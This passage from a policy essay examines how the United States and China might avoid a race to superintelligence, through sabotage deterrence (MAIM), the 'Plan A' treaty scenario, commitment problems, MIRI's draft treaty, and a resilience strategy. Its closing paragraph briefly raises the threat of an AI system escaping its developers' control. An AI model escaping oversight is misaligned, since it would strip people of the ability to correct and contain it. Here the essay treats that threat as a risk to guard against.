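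States could also make their projects harder to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that if a state secured its projects against hackers and spies, its rivals could threaten it only with missiles, and would have to choose between risking a war and doing nothing. Spreading the work over many smaller sites would make even missiles less useful.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI powers, because AI projects are easy to sabotage. They want governments to make this situation safer by agreeing in advance how to rank responses by severity, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. They also expect spies to learn of large projects, because these employ many people and run on insecure networks.

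The reply is convincing for today's largest data centres, which satellites can find and power cuts can stop. It will be less convincing if better algorithms let smaller sites do the same work. The reply also doesn't settle what should count as a bid for dominance. A rival could see Anthropic's growing use of AI in its own research as an intelligence explosion in progress or as an ordinary gain in productivity.

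### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that proposed a five-year pause, now wants to write mutual vulnerability into a treaty. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July that the group was calling for superintelligence to be delayed until 2040. The group's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", describes a scenario in which action by the American and Chinese governments prevents superintelligence from arriving in 2030. The group presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast.

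The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the terms in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both can inspect. They then cap AI capabilities and raise the cap together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, when AI systems are about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Either country can destroy the other's computing power if it is willing to lose its own.

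The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The remaining 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 of the chips that Epoch AI counted, but Koopmanschap and Barten expected to lose track of about a million. A secret project may therefore need less time than the group estimates.

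Plan A improves on MAIM in one respect, because each government would learn what its rival was doing from inspectors rather than spies. But the governments would still have to agree on what to forbid. In the story, a Chinese company finds in 2031 that it may be able to build AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators think this is safe, American ones don't, and the two presidents threaten each other until both agree to ban it. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that treaties exist to replace this kind of bargaining with a procedure, and that governments will hesitate to make their economies vulnerable to a rival without such a procedure. A member of the Plan A team replies that the group debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but that research in the open and mutual vulnerability would still be better than the present situation.

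The same critic warns that a government might use the power to destroy computers for some other purpose. China might do so if it depended on AI less than the United States did. In Grieco's formula, a state that loses 1 while its rival loses 2 counts this as a gain if its concern about relative position, *k*, is above 1. As economies rely more on AI, destroying computers would do more damage. This makes the threat a stronger deterrent but also makes an unequal loss more tempting to inflict.

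### What a laggard would need to be promised

Alexander thinks China would accept Plan A because it is losing the AI race and would prefer an enforced tie. *Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China sees it that way. It puts the American lead in AI at about eight months, but China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries and may not believe it needs the deal. The Plan A team concedes that this would weaken China's motive to accept it, though it would strengthen America's.

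Plan A also faces the same disagreement over the American lead as a freeze would. It offers China access to American algorithms and gives Chinese firms time to catch up. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that these are the concessions most likely to lose Washington's support.

Sharing the benefits of superintelligence might avoid this problem, because money is easier to divide than a lead. Suppose China thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of winning a race that carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. Using the payoffs in the worked example, racing is worth 0.085 to China. If China stands aside, the United States can be more careful, which reduces the risk to 2 per cent. China then does better to stand aside if it expects at least 17 per cent of the benefits. A promise of 30 per cent is therefore enough if China is more than 56 per cent sure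 that the United States will keep it, and a promise of half is enough if China is at least 34 per cent sure.

Such promises are hard to believe because of what the political scientist James Fearon called a commitment problem. He argued in 1995 that two states may fight even when both can see a bargain they would prefer to war. A state that is growing stronger can promise to treat its rival generously, but once it is stronger it can demand more. The rival foresees this and may fight while it still has a chance of winning. A country with the only superintelligence could easily demand new terms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war especially likely if a state cannot credibly commit in advance not to use AGI to dominate others.

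The United States could compensate China before the shift in power, while China could still choose whether to race, for instance by giving it chips or access to models. China could keep these if the deal collapsed, so it would not need to trust the United States as much, but the United States would need to trust China more.

Plan A's shared limit is another answer, since both countries would have equally capable AI and neither would have to wait for a share. But equally capable AI would not guarantee equal power. Alexander notes that if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, America's would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years. Plan A therefore restricts the fastest growth to special zones that all parties monitor. Other countries would get data centres, access to the AI and some of the wealth in return for following the rules. Alexander calls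 this a "nice gesture", because those countries could do little by themselves. Their weakness would also give them good reason to doubt that the promise would be kept.

Fearon's chapter on nuclear weapons in the Perry World House volume suggests that power might shift less between the United States and China than the commitment problem assumes. He doubts that AGI could make a disarming attack reliable, because thousands of steps would have to go right and nobody could rehearse them. If 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is only 37 per cent. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon compares a serious crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the weaker side can win if it cares more and will accept a greater risk of nuclear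 war.

If Fearon is right, China's nuclear weapons could protect it from conquest even after it lost the AI race, so it has less reason to fear an American victory. But a threat of nuclear war over an unpaid share of AI profits would not be believable. Countries without nuclear weapons would lack even the protection against conquest. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that pursue their own aims, and a nuclear arsenal would do little to deter such a system.

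### Joining and leaving a treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, have drafted an agreement to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* offers treaty language as an illustration, and its authors say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about such a treaty, says it would have to cover the whole world because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. The speaker adds that racing to stay ahead of China might leave only a couple of months to solve the safety problems.

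MIRI's researchers admit that their proposed agreement would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing is more dangerous. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent may well not accept them.

A minimum participation rule protects the countries that join a treaty first. Suppose the two countries in the original prisoner's dilemma can sign a treaty that binds neither until both have signed. A country that signs alone can keep racing, so it gets 2 instead of 1. A country that refuses gets 2 instead of 4, because its rival isn't bound either. If both sign, each gets 3, so signing never leaves a country worse off than refusing. The rule doesn't prevent cheating after both have signed, so the treaty still needs inspections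 and penalties.

It is hard to decide which countries, or how many, must join a treaty before it takes effect. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it limited. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs 44 named countries and is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. An AI treaty that required every country able to host a data centre to join would give each of them a veto. One that took effect once its members held, say, 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips would need the United States and China but not most other countries.

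Members could then refuse to sell chips and chip-making equipment to outsiders, much as the Montreal Protocol's members refused to trade CFCs with non-members. If both the United States and China belonged, an outsider would find it very hard to build a frontier data centre. The threat would give China much less reason to join, because the United States already restricts its access to chips, so Washington would have to offer to lift some of those restrictions for members.

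Enforcement would also have to work against a great power that was reluctant to comply. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, argues that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements and using its power to stop others from enforcing the rules. Delivering benefits in instalments, after each successful inspection, would limit what a cheating member could collect. Hardware locks that both sides had agreed to would be harder to evade than a court ruling.

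Exit rules matter because leaving a treaty can be as dangerous as cheating on it. A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw with three months' notice. In Gan's example, after a two-year pause the follower could reach the leader's frozen level in 5.7 months, so that notice period would let a departing country do all the planning before its duties ended and about half of the work afterwards. A longer notice period would help only if inspectors stayed and the country's largest data centres remained under the treaty's limits throughout.

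A permanent treaty would avoid a last-minute race before expiry but might be harder to negotiate. Fearon pointed out in 1998 that the longer states expect an agreement to last, the more reason they have to hold out for better terms. Plan A's designers worry more about waiting too long. Alexander cites the collapse of nuclear agreements with Russia and Iran, and thinks governments should finish what they want to do under the deal within a decade or two. MIRI's condition for ending the treaty, that people can build superintelligence safely, avoids a fixed date, but someone both sides trust would have to decide when it has been met.

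### Preparing without a deal

A government can also reduce some of the danger without its rival's agreement. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter military uses of AI by its adversaries. They aim to avoid a strategic disaster however AGI arrives and to leave American leaders with as many choices as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

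Mueller's chapter in the Perry World House volume describes three ways a state can prevent an attack on an AI project: make the attack likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology. Rideout puts most weight on making attacks fail, which is also easier to begin than a treaty because the United States would not have to trust China or wait for inspectors.

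Resilience raises a country's payoff from being left behind. That could make a cautious policy easier to defend in Washington, since a country that can survive coming second risks less by slowing down. But unless racing is penalized, resilience turns the game into chicken, and China might race while the United States holds back.

Resilience also weakens deterrence by sabotage. If American data centres could survive any attack short of war, China could no longer threaten to disable a reckless American project, and it would have more reason to race or to prepare missile strikes. Protection from foreign attackers also does not stop an AI from escaping its developers' control. Backup power, secure networks and rapid detection of AI-driven attacks would help contain a system that was still weak enough for people to defeat, which is a reason to build them even without a treaty.
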